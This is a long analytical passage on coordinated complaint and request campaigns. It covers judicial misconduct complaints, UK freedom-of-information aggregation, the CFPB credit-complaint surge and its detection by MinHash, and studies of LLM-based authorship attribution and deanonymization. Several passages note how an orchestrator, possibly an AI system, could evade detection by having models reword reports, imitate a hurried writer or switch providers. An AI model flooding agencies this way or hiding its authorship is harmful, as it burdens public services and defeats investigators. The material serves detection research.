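Before the council issued the order, the chief judge had dismissed four of the new complaints because they challenged Cannon's decisions in the case, which is a matter for an appeal, or lacked enough evidence to suggest misconduct. The council explained why many of the others would fail too. Some asked the chief judge to reassign the case, which neither the chief judge nor the council had the power to do through a misconduct complaint. Others objected to Cannon's delays, but a delay in a single case counts as misconduct only if the judge had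 an improper motive, and the complainants had only speculated about that. Cannon also did not have to withdraw just because Trump had appointed her.

The council departed from the rule by posting the order on the court's website instead of sending a copy to each complainant. Some people may therefore never have learned that the clerk had refused their complaints. The council said exceptional circumstances made individual notice unjust or contrary to the rule's purpose. This is debatable, since the commentary had anticipated hundreds of complaints and the rule still required individual notice.

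### What the court still had to consider

The clerk could refuse a complaint only to the extent that it resembled an earlier one, so complainants could still raise something new. Two later orders show how this worked. Neither names the judge, but both cite the May order and describe the same case.

The first, the Eleventh Circuit's order on *Judicial Complaint Nos. 11-24-90078* and others, dealt with complaints from 48 people. Chief Judge William Pryor set aside the allegations the court had already considered and found six new ones. Complainants alleged, for example, that the judge had mistreated her law clerks, taken bribes, and tried to prevent appeals by issuing orders without a written document. Pryor answered each allegation separately and dismissed them all.

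One of the six resembles the late accounts in the example of the thirty campaigners. Many complainants cited a news article which said that the judge had attended two expenses-paid seminars at a luxury resort, and that the required disclosure reports did not appear online until journalists asked about them. The clerk of her court blamed technical problems. Pryor did not dispute that the reports were late, but under the conduct rules a judge commits misconduct only by "knowingly violating" the disclosure requirements, and nobody had shown that this judge had done so. A campaigner who files a charity's accounts eleven days late has no such defence if the penalty applies regardless of intent.

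The second order, from the Eleventh Circuit on *Judicial Complaint Nos. 11-24-90138* and others, covered 19 more complainants and seven allegations. Three were new, including a claim that two other federal judges had urged her not to take the case. The other four, including the late disclosure reports, closely matched allegations in the first order. Pryor answered these four again, although he could probably have refused to consider them because they were repetitive.

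### Why this is a modest power

If the council was wrong about the campaign, its mistake did little harm. Even if all 1,000 people had written independently, their complaints would still have contained allegations that the chief judge had decided or was going to decide, and a thousandth copy would not have made a ruling by Cannon any more or less improper. The council also did not take away anyone's right to complain about something else. It therefore needed much weaker evidence of a common origin than it would have needed to punish the senders.

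A complainant whose case the chief judge dismisses can ask the council to review the decision, but people whose complaints the clerk refused had no decision to challenge. The court also processed fewer complaints than people had sent, so its caseload no longer reflected how many people objected. An accurate count matters more to an inspection office that uses complaints to decide where to send its staff than to a court deciding whether one judge broke the rules.

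The rule would not have protected Cannon from a well-founded complaint. If one complaint had contained good evidence of serious misconduct, the chief judge would normally have had to appoint a committee to investigate it, regardless of who had organised the others. Under Rule 11, even a complaint that repeats a dismissed allegation should be considered if it adds important new information, unless it amounts to harassment of the judge.

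### Adding up the cost of information requests

The British rule can have harsher consequences for the senders. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets people request information from public authorities, which can refuse if finding it would cost too much. *Requests where the cost of compliance exceeds the appropriate limit (section 12)*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, gives the limit as £600 for central government and £450 for most other bodies. Staff time counts at £25 an hour, so the limits amount to 24 and 18 hours of work.

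People could get round the limit by dividing a large request among themselves. *The Freedom of Information and Data Protection (Appropriate Limit and Fees) Regulations* (2004) therefore let an authority add up the costs of several requests if they meet three conditions:

- They come from one person, or from different people who appear to the authority to be "acting in concert or in pursuance of a campaign".
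- They relate, to any extent, to the same or similar information.
- The authority receives them within 60 consecutive working days.

Suppose ten residents each ask a council for records that take three hours to find. Each request costs £75, far below the limit. If the residents appear to be working together and the records are similar, the council can count each request as costing £750 and refuse all ten. Under the American rule, the court decides an allegation once before refusing the copies, but these residents may get no answer at all. The council should normally help them narrow their requests, however.

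The ICO's reading of the deadlines limits this power. An authority normally has 20 working days to reply to a request, and when deciding whether to refuse it, the authority cannot count others that arrive after that deadline. In one example from the ICO's guidance, a council receives a request on 1 September that would cost £300 to answer, and misses the deadline. On 1 October it receives a similar request that would cost £200. The council can refuse the second request because it may look back 60 working days and the total exceeds £450, but it cannot use the second request to justify not answering the first.

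### Showing that people acted together

An authority can also refuse vexatious requests, such as those meant to disrupt its work, and here too it may take into account that several people are acting together. In the ICO's *Are requests made as part of a campaign vexatious?*, the regulator lists evidence that could support such a link:

- identical or very similar requests
- emails in which one requester mentions or copies in another
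- an unusual pattern, such as many requests in a short time
- a group's website that refers to a campaign against the authority

The authority must first rule out that many people became interested in the same subject independently, perhaps because of a news story. The Eleventh Circuit's council did not mention checking for this. The ICO also warns that a campaign is not vexatious in itself and may reflect a legitimate public concern. In *Council of the University of Durham* (2021), the ICO found that the university had not shown that a request was vexatious, even though it exactly repeated another person's, and told the university to respond again.

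The First-tier Tribunal's *Albert Edward Poole v The Information Commissioner* (2024) shows how an authority can fail to prove a link. Poole had helped found a group that opposed the sale of playing fields in Tenterden, England. The Department for Education refused to answer Poole's questions about the sale, arguing that they were part of a series of 21 requests from Poole and others in the group. The case fell under separate rules for environmental information, but the tribunal weighed much the same factors as it would for a vexatious request.

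The main evidence that the requesters had acted together was Poole's founding role and a statement that "I along with Limes Land Protection Group" had made numerous requests. Poole replied that only seven of the 21 were his, and that the rest came from a person outside the group who had helped it with a submission. The tribunal accepted this and noted that the Commissioner had not tried to show a connection through shared acronyms, language or typefaces, or through emails copied to other members. The department produced a list of the requests only when the tribunal demanded one. Many residents cared about the fields, so their shared opposition did not show that they had coordinated their requests, and the department had to answer Poole's questions.

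Better records led to a different result in the First-tier Tribunal's *Colin Webb v Information Commissioner* (2026). Colin Webb had asked the ICO about a small parish council's data protection registration. The ICO refused because a Colin Webb had already sent it a long series of requests and complaints about that council, including one very similar to this request. Webb replied that the earlier requester was his son, who had the same name and address. The ICO first insisted that they were one person, and later argued that if they were two, they were acting together.

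The tribunal found a clear "pattern of linkage" and dismissed the appeal. On 14 July 2024, two email accounts in the names of the father and son had sent the police very similar messages one minute apart. The two accounts had sent other similar pairs of messages, and nobody else had shown any interest in the parish council. This was much stronger evidence of linkage than a shared cause would have been, and it meant the tribunal did not have to decide whether one person or two had written the messages.

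The ICO issued guidance on AI-generated FOI requests in 2026, when government departments were receiving record numbers of requests (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, using AI does not make a request invalid, but authorities may consider refusing when a group uses it to send many requests as part of a campaign. To prove there is a campaign, authorities will probably have to rely more on timing and correspondence than on similar wording.

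### One true report about each target

Neither rule would help the thirty campaigners. Suppose, as the best case for Rule 10(b), that the targets were thirty judges in one circuit who had each knowingly filed a disclosure report late. Each judge would be the subject of one complaint, worded differently from the rest. Deciding whether the first judge had broken the rules would not settle whether the second had, so the chief judge would have to consider all thirty complaints. The clerk would have no repeated complaints to refuse, even if the senders admitted that one person had recruited them.

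The British rule would fail for similar reasons if it were adapted to enforcement reports. An unlicensed sign, late accounts and an unlicensed fence are hardly "the same or similar" matters, and the ICO warns authorities that a common theme may not be enough. The rule also counts only requests made to one authority within 60 working days, or about twelve weeks, so an orchestrator could avoid it by dividing the reports among a dozen offices or spreading them over a year.

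Loosening those conditions would create a worse problem. If a buildings office refused thirty reports about signs because of the total cost of inspecting them, it would leave thirty real violations uncorrected, perhaps including a sign about to fall.

If the orchestrator sent thirty reports about one sign, an inspector could refuse the repeats and visit only once, which would spare the owner repeated visits but not the fine. The American exception for harassment might also help a target who faces one investigation after another. According to the commentary, whether a renewed investigation goes too far depends on how serious the matter is and how strong the new evidence is. An enforcement body could weigh a series of trivial reports about one person in the same way. But each of the thirty campaigners is the subject of only one report, so an official looking at any one file would see no sign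 of harassment.

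## The surge in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer finance in the United States, receives many complaints that have identical wording but concern different people's credit records. One person's record may be wrong even if the next person's is right, so the CFPB cannot refuse copies the way a court can refuse the thousandth copy of a complaint about a judge because it has already ruled on the first.

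Most of these complainants want something for themselves, usually the removal of an entry that makes it harder to borrow, and nobody has suggested that a single party arranged all the complaints. The complaints also seldom lead to punishment now. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, the CFPB has started one enforcement case since it announced new priorities in 2025 and 2026. It previously started between 8 and 56 a year. But the complaints show, on a very large scale, what copied wording can and cannot prove.

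### Why complaints doubled

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep records of how Americans repay their debts and sell reports to lenders. When someone complains to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about one of these credit bureaus, the agency forwards the complaint to the company for a reply. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the agency received 352,400 complaints of all kinds in 2019, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints (88 percent) concerned credit reports or similar records, such as background checks.

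The number of complaints has kept growing in 2026, but apparently more slowly. GAO counted almost 5.4 million complaints that the CFPB sent to companies between January and September, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026). That is about as many as it counted in all of 2025, so at the same pace the 2026 total would be about a third higher.

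Complaints outnumber the people who file them. One form can cover up to four companies, and each company receives its own complaint. The 5.1 million complaints about the three credit bureaus in 2025 could therefore have come from as few as 1.7 million forms, and from even fewer people, since some complain repeatedly.

In June 2026 the CFPB blamed the growth partly on credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge damaging entries in their records. It also blamed influencers who urge their followers to complain, AI tools that act for their users, and new businesses that dispute accurate information. In its annual report, the CFPB adds that language models and AI agents "empower bad actors to flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions", but it does not estimate how many complaints AI wrote or sent.

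Consumer advocates reply that credit records do contain many mistakes. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) cites a 2012 study in which the Federal Trade Commission found verified errors in the reports of one consumer in five. For one consumer in twenty, the errors were serious enough to make credit more expensive or unavailable. With tens of millions of people affected, even a small rise in the share who complain would produce a huge number of complaints. The center also notes that companies flagged only about 3 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from an unauthorised third party.

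Both sides could be partly right. Errors explain why millions of people have something to complain about. But later studies found similar error rates, so errors alone cannot explain why complaints doubled in a year. Complaining probably became easier or more popular, and templates, influencers and AI could all have caused that without making the complaints false.

The 3 percent figure is also a weak guide, because companies can flag only what they detect and never see the complaints that the CFPB has already stopped. In 2025 companies returned 10 percent of credit reporting complaints without a substantive answer. Suspected fraud was the main reason, but one credit bureau made more than 90 percent of the returns for suspected fraud. Since people often send the same complaint to all three credit bureaus, that bureau's high share probably reflects its policy more than the complaints it received.

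The outcomes of the complaints do not show how many were valid either. In 2025 companies reported changing a record or taking similar action in response to 40 percent of credit reporting complaints. However, ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025, while Equifax showed no similar decline. Complaints are unlikely to have suddenly become baseless at only one of the companies. GAO tried to examine the CFPB's data more closely, but the CFPB did not answer its questions about reliability, and GAO could not verify the CFPB's account of misuse.

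### Finding copies among millions of texts

Exact copies are easy to find. A program removes differences in capitals and spacing, then converts each complaint into a short code called a hash. Identical texts always get the same hash, so sorting by hash puts identical complaints next to each other.

Changing a single word produces a completely different code, so finding near-duplicates requires another method. A common one, MinHash, starts by splitting each text into overlapping sequences of a few words. Take two invented complaints, "this account is not mine please remove it" and "this account is not mine please delete it". Each contains six sequences of three words. Together they contain eight distinct sequences, four of which appear in both, so their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5.

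Comparing full lists of sequences would take too long with millions of texts, so the program reduces each list to a short signature. It assigns every sequence a number that looks random and records the lowest number in each text. It then repeats this with new numbers. The table shows four rounds.

| Sequence | Complaint | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this account is | both | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
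| account is not | both | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| is not mine | both | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| not mine please | both | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| mine please remove | first | 6 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| please remove it | first | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| mine please delete | second | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| please delete it | second | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| **Lowest in first complaint** | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Lowest in second complaint** | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

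The signatures, 1-1-1-3 and 1-2-1-1, agree in two of the four rounds, which gives the correct similarity of 0.5. In any round, each of the eight sequences is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the two complaints match only if the sequence that has it is one of the four they share. The probability of a match therefore equals the similarity. Four rounds would often give a poor estimate, but with 128 rounds the typical error is only about 0.04.

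The 3.8 million texts form about 7.2 trillion pairs, too many to compare one by one even with short signatures. The program therefore cuts each signature into blocks and compares two texts only if at least one block is identical. With 16 blocks of eight numbers, it compares a pair of similarity *s* with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁶. This probability is 97 percent for a similarity of 0.82, 6 percent for 0.5, and about one in 24,000 for 0.2. The program can then check the remaining pairs in full.

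The method measures shared wording rather than shared meaning. "Take this debt off my file because I never opened it" makes much the same request as the two complaints above, but it shares no three-word sequence with them, so its similarity to both is zero.

### What a shared template proves

In August 2026 Frank on Fraud, a blog for fraud-prevention professionals, applied both methods to the CFPB's public data. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* describes how the blogger had Anthropic's model Claude Fable analyse about 3.8 million complaints published with the consumer's own account. About 1.7 million matched at least one other complaint word for word, and about 2 million were identical or very similar to another. Exact copies made up 3.2 percent of the accounts published for 2015 and 59.3 percent of those for 2025.

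The 1.7 million may overstate how many people used templates. If someone sends one account to three credit bureaus, it can appear three times in the data, and the post does not mention removing such repeats. But sending an account to three bureaus cannot explain the 204 texts that each appeared at least 1,000 times and together made up 886,847 complaints. The CFPB's annual report has no comparable figure. The 302,200 duplicates it counts in 2025 are complaints that companies said they had already answered.

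The CFPB said in August that it would stop publishing consumers' complaint narratives, as Berry reported in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026). Outsiders will therefore not be able to repeat the analysis on new complaints.

The blogger concludes that the copies came from templates and calls them "bogus". The evidence for templates is strong. The most common text, a privacy notice that cites a federal law, appeared in 93,287 complaints from April 2022 on. Of these, 30,110 contained the same grammatical error, so they almost certainly came from one version of the text.

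The notice's author is not necessarily an orchestrator. The notice appeared in thousands of TikTok videos, and sellers offered it on Gumroad and Etsy for $5 to $15. Someone who sells a template does not normally choose who will complain or about which debt. A credit repair firm that files complaints for hundreds of customers is much closer to an orchestrator, but its complaints could have the same wording as those from people who used the template themselves. An investigator could tell the two apart by looking for shared accounts, telephone numbers or payments. The post found that template use was concentrated in some postal areas, particularly around Fort Worth, Texas. This could point to local firms, but friends and relatives may also pass templates around.

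Copying also does not show that a complaint is false. Someone whose record includes a stranger's debt may use a template because they do not know which law to cite. In the blogger's analysis, companies reported making changes after 45.8 percent of template complaints, compared with 20.6 percent for complainants in general. The blogger thinks the templates work because their language worries the companies' compliance staff. The rate could also be higher because people with valid complaints are more likely to look for a template.

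Companies also copy text. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) identifies nearly identical replies that credit bureaus sent more than 1,000 times. A form reply can still be correct, though it may take little effort to send.

### AI's part in the surge

Exact copies are poor evidence that AI wrote the complaints, because a language model drafting separate letters for a thousand people will normally vary the wording. Chatbots also cannot explain the early growth. Complaints to the CFPB nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

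Schmitz and colleagues faced the same problem in their study of "agentic flooding", their term for surges in requests that AI agents cause and that seriously strain a government service. They searched 12 countries, using a language model to gather information and people to check it, and began with 2,288 candidate services. To include a case, they required three things:

- a plausible way in which AI could make requests cheaper
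- evidence that the number or complexity of requests had changed
- a statement by officials or a reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases that met these conditions, and only outside sources blamed it in the other 26. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the surges, because policy changes and the economy also affect demand, and some surges began before ChatGPT.

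The researchers argue that if AI were not involved, many different bodies would have had to make the same mistake independently. The argument is reasonable, but officials who read the same news about AI are not fully independent. A statement like the CFPB's, in which the agency blames AI without measuring its use, could also satisfy the third condition. In 87 percent of the cases, people used AI to write text with little effort and generally did the rest themselves. The researchers had not yet seen evidence of more sophisticated uses, such as agents navigating government websites on their own.

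Few people have measured AI use in complaints. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, reports a figure from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. In a small sample of cases, up to a third of responses to the service's initial assessments appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted. The share among first complaints could be different, and Harris does not explain how staff recognised the AI text.

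Even so, AI-written text is a weaker clue to an orchestrator when many other complainants also use AI, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an office receives 10,000 complaints, an orchestrator used AI to write 30 of them, and a detector identifies AI text perfectly. If 1 percent of the other complainants use AI, the detector flags about 130 complaints, and 23 percent of those come from the orchestrator. If a third of the others use AI, it flags more than 3,300, and fewer than 1 percent come from the orchestrator.

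AI text could still be informative if the investigator had already picked out a group for another reason. If all thirty complaints about AI campaigners were AI-written, compared with a third of the complaints about everyone else, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. But the thirty complainants might belong to the same online forum and all use an assistant somebody there recommended. An orchestrator could also make the AI text harder to detect by telling its model to write like a hurried person.

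Screening for repeated phrases gives people another reason to use AI, since a credit repair firm whose letters keep getting rejected could have a chatbot reword each one. According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the CFPB has acknowledged that credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and that the companies need to work out how to respond to complaints that consumers draft with ChatGPT.

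### When a company may ignore a correct dispute

In the US, a person who finds a mistake in their credit record can dispute it with the credit bureau or directly with the lender or debt collector that supplied the information. A company that receives a direct dispute must normally investigate and correct any error within 30 days, according to Collection Advisor, a trade magazine for debt collectors. But under the regulation 12 CFR 1022.43, it does not have to investigate if it reasonably believes that a credit repair organisation submitted the dispute, prepared it for the consumer or supplied the form.

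The exception applies even if the dispute is correct. It also covers tax-exempt nonprofits that would otherwise legally count as credit repair organisations. The CFPB's published text of the regulation still contained the exception in late June 2026.

This power goes further than those in the earlier cases, because a reasonable belief about who prepared the dispute is enough to use it. The Justice Department had reasons besides common origin for ending the investor group's lawsuits, and the court in Judge Cannon's case still had to answer the first version of each allegation.

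Without the exception, a repair firm could dispute accurate debts in bulk and hope that lenders would delete the entries to avoid the cost of investigating. Collection Advisor describes senders of bulk letters who try to hide that they are not the consumer. Under the exception, consumers can still seek an investigation by writing their own letter or complaining to the credit bureau.

But companies can easily suspect the wrong people, as the credit bureaus did when they screened complaints that the CFPB had forwarded. The bureaus had a separate legal duty to review many of these complaints. The CFPB (2023) says it had earlier found that they failed to review most of them because of unsubstantiated suspicions about third parties. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2023), automatic screening blocked complaints with generic wording, probably including some that had not come from third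 parties.

Foley's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues 2022 Annual Report* shows that the credit bureaus reported giving relief in 14 percent of complaints when such screening was more common, and in over 56 percent when it was less common. If the complaints in both periods were similar, screening denied relief to about three quarters of the people who would otherwise have received it. The real effect may have been smaller, because the CFPB was also pressing the companies to improve, and a company may delete an accurate entry to save trouble. But such a large difference is hard to explain if the screening mainly stopped worthless complaints.

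ProPublica describes the case of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado whose credit record included a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. In December 2025 she sent TransUnion a dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it believed the dispute had not come from her. She sued all three credit bureaus the following month.

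The exception for direct disputes has two further weaknesses. First, the company itself judges whether its suspicion is reasonable, and it saves the cost of an investigation if it decides that it is. Second, although the rule is meant to discourage bulk disputes, it gives repair firms a reason to hide their involvement, because companies can easily ignore letters that a firm openly signs but may answer a firm that poses as the consumer.

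The CFPB's own complaint system lets third parties complain for consumers if they have permission and disclose their involvement. This seems a better approach, because a firm can identify itself and its customer can still get an answer. In 2026 the agency also began requiring people to verify an email address and a mobile number when they create online accounts. That makes it harder to pose as thousands of consumers, but adds little difficulty for someone posing as thirty.

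Other changes mostly burden genuine complainants. Since February 2026 the CFPB has told people to dispute credit reporting errors with the credit bureau and wait 45 days before complaining to the agency. The National Consumer Law Center says the law does not require this. The credit bureaus' trade association also asked the agency to restrict multiple complaints from one network address. That would hinder some credit repair firms, but also families and library users who share a connection.

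An enforcement body could adopt its own version of the credit repair exception and drop any report it reasonably believed an orchestrator had prepared. That would protect the thirty campaigners from fines, but it could also leave a dangerous violation uncorrected. Unlike a repair firm's customers, the people in danger did not choose who sent the report and may not know they could send another.

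## Experiments on linking anonymous texts by their style

The fraud blogger could find copied complaints because the senders had not reworded them. If an orchestrator words every report differently, an investigator has to look for writing habits that all the reports share. Stylometry tries to measure those habits. In 2026 several research groups showed that language models can recognise authors far better than older methods, but mostly from texts longer and more personal than a report about a shop sign.

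### Measuring style

Classical stylometry counts features that writers seldom control. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes two of the main kinds. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", carry little meaning, so their frequency depends more on the writer than on the subject. Character sequences are runs of a few letters, spaces or punctuation marks, and counting them captures spelling, word endings and punctuation.

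The analyst then needs a measure of the distance between two texts. An influential one is Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002. For each common word, the analyst scores each text by how many standard deviations its usage is above or below the collection's average. Delta is the average gap between the two texts' scores across these words. Here are some invented scores for three reports.

| Word | Report A | Report B | Report C |
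|---|---|---|---|
| the | +0.5 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| of | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| but | −0.6 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| which | +1.5 | +1.3 | −0.3 |

The gaps between A and B are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which average to a Delta of about 0.28. The Delta for A and C is 1.65, so A and B are much more likely to share an author than A and C. A real analysis would normally use a hundred or more words.

Short texts make these scores unreliable. If someone uses "the" for 6 percent of all words, its share could easily be anywhere from 2 to 10 percent in a 100-word report, but would usually be between 5.5 and 6.5 percent in 10,000 words. Mikros gives the example of twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", that connected the Unabomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. Each expression is ordinary, but few people would use all twelve. The manifesto had room for them all because it was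 about 35,000 words long, whereas a complaint form would be too short.

### Long histories full of personal facts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match anonymous accounts to people, or to the same people's other accounts. They built three sets of test data for which they knew the right answers:

- 987 LinkedIn profiles, to match with their owners' accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, among about 89,000 accounts. The owners had linked the two publicly, and the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers.
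- 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in one large forum and in smaller ones. The researchers made two profiles of each user's film opinions, one from the large forum and one from the others.
- 5,000 Reddit users whose comments the researchers split into an earlier and a later profile, with a year's gap between them. They added 5,000 other people's profiles as distractors.

The method has four steps. First, a language model reads an account's posts and extracts clues about the person, such as job, city and interests. The second step converts the clues into a list of numbers, with similar people getting similar lists, and finds the candidates whose lists are closest. Third, a more capable model reads a shortlist of 15 to 100 candidates and picks the best match. In the last step, calibration, a model rates its confidence in each match or compares matches two at a time, and the researchers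 discard those that fall below a threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer matches, but a larger share of them are correct.

The method found 68 percent of the target accounts among 1,000 Hacker News candidates and 55 percent among all 89,000, using a threshold at which 90 percent of the proposed matches were right. The researchers also adapted an older technique that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film profiles. It found 0.1 percent of the target accounts among all 89,000 candidates at the same precision.

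The method did much worse when people had revealed little. In the film test, it found 8.5 percent of users at 90 percent precision. It found 3 percent of those who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues explain that their method relies mainly on what people say, and less on how they say it. Someone who has posted hundreds of comments has probably mentioned a job, a town and a few hobbies. A formal report contains an address, a date and a violation, all facts about the target. The sender has no reason to add anything personal, so the method's first step would extract almost nothing about the sender from thirty such reports.

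### Matching one text to another

Two other experiments are closer to an investigator's problem because they focus on writing style. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang (2026) tried to find reviews by the same person among 147,367 anonymous reviews of papers submitted over three years to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The average review length was between about 2,500 and 3,200, apparently in characters, which would be roughly 400 to 500 words.

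Their method first uses a simple similarity search to pick the 2,000 reviews closest to the target. A language model then compares them with the target in groups of ten, keeps the two closest matches from each group, and repeats this until at most 20 are left. The researchers repeated these rounds five times with different groups and gave more points to reviews that lasted more rounds.

Nine volunteers supplied 25 of their own reviews and checked the results. In seven cases (28 percent), the top five included another review by the same person, and in 11 cases (44 percent), the top 20 did. Random guessing would put one in the top 20 about 0.13 percent of the time. This is impressive for a search through tens of thousands of texts, but with only 25 cases, the true top-20 rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds. Even when a search succeeded, the top 20 could include 19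 reviews by other people.

The same method did better on blogs and emails. It ranked another text by the same author in the top 20 for 94 percent of blog posts and 88 percent of emails. But the email test was easier in one way, because each of its 174 authors had written 50 of the emails, so random guessing would have succeeded about 11 percent of the time.

The second experiment used news articles. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang (2026) combined classical measurements of style with a language model in a method they call SALA. A program measures features such as the number of distinct words, sentence length and punctuation. The model uses these figures and its own description of the style to judge whether two texts share an author.

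In the easier test, SALA had to pick out a known author's articles from a set in which half were by other people. With 500 earlier articles by that author, it achieved an F1 score of 0.827 out of 1. With ten earlier articles, the score fell to 0.674. When SALA had to tell ten possible authors apart, it scored 0.363 even with 500 articles for each.

In the harder test, SALA received an article but no list of suspects. With a database of known authors, its first guess was right for 7.8 percent of articles. When it had to find candidates by searching the web, it never succeeded. An investigator with thirty anonymous reports would have no earlier texts by the orchestrator and no list of suspects, and so would be in a worse position than in either test.

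### Authors a model has already read

The newest models can identify an author without a list of suspects or sample texts if they saw enough of the author's writing in training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without letting them search the web. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55 percent of about 15,000 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Nobody had published these reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also gave the right username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments.

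A short text can be enough to identify a prolific author. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of her writing, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers.

The models almost never identify unfamiliar authors. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of 91 stories by writers it had rated as unknown. Accuracy also fell when a text was AI-written, since the text had no human style to recognise. These models could therefore expose a well-known blogger who sends complaints under thirty names in the blogger's usual prose, but they would be little use against someone who has published nothing or an AI system that drafts the reports itself.

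### What rewriting removes

A human orchestrator could also hide by asking a language model to rewrite each report. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) tested how this changes style. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, and compared the rewrites with the originals on 13 measures, including function words, vocabulary and punctuation.

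When he asked the models only to improve the stories, all three changed each measure in the same direction. The rewrites had fewer function words and contractions, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. The share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only about a third.

GPT-5.4 pulled texts towards this common profile the least and Gemini the most. Van Nuenen then tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone. The nearest of the 300 originals was the right one for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 percent expected by chance.

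SALA lost much less accuracy in a similar test, where its score for recognising one known author fell from 0.827 to 0.762 after a model had paraphrased the articles. But SALA had 500 samples of that author's work and only had to make a yes-or-no decision, whereas van Nuenen's test required picking one story out of 300. When the researchers told the model which features had identified the author and asked it to change them, SALA's score dropped to 0.561, not much better than guessing.

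Rewriting a text hides its author's style more than it hides what the author knows. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) removed the reviewers' names from 298 reviews of scientific papers and tried to match each review to a paper by the same person among a median of 414 candidates. They measured separately how much content and style helped, in bits, where one bit is equivalent to halving the number of candidates. Content provided 1.12 bits. Style provided 0.43, equivalent to ruling out about a quarter of the candidates. After a model heavily rewrote the reviews, content still provided 1.09 bits, but style provided only 0.17, equivalent to ruling out about a tenth.

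Scientific reviewers reveal their expertise through the tests they ask for and the methods they cite. The nearest equivalents in complaints would be details that few people could know, or a habit of citing an obscure subsection of the sign rules. An orchestrator who works from public records may show neither.

Rewriting with the same assistant also makes unrelated people's texts look alike. It might be possible to distinguish complaints that a model polished from those it wrote from scratch. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 45,000 human and AI-written texts with 273,420 human texts that AI had edited. The AI-written texts had a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of word frequencies than the human ones. Edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than before editing, and their word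 frequencies were less evenly spread.

An investigator could check whether AI wrote a group of reports from scratch while most other complainants used it only for editing. That pattern would still be weak evidence of an orchestrator.

### Naming the model

Models can often identify which company's model wrote a text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35 percent of texts from eight other companies. It was very poor at naming the exact version, getting one right out of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It also attributed nearly all texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's output.

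Smaller programs can do this too. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) trained one to recognise which of four model families had written a short political analysis, with a fifth category for other models. It scored an F1 of 0.978 on analyses of political statements that were not in its training data. Removing the models' names from the prompts did not hide their styles. In this experiment, however, all the models had the same instructions, whereas an orchestrator could tell its model to write like an impatient neighbour.

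Knowing the model does not identify its user, because a company serves the same model to huge numbers of people. Suppose half of all AI-written complaints in a city come from one company's models, 30 percent from a second company's and 20 percent from a third's. Two unrelated AI-written complaints would come from the same company's models 38 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If an orchestrator always used one company's models, a match would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, compared with about 8,000 for a shared error in the copying example. An orchestrator could remove this small clue by switching between companies.

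The same problem arises if the orchestrator is an AI system. Many copies of a model run at once for different users, and an investigator could not tell from the text which copy had written it or whether a user had asked for it. The company's records might show this, but the investigator would have to obtain them.

### Ninety-five true links among five hundred false ones

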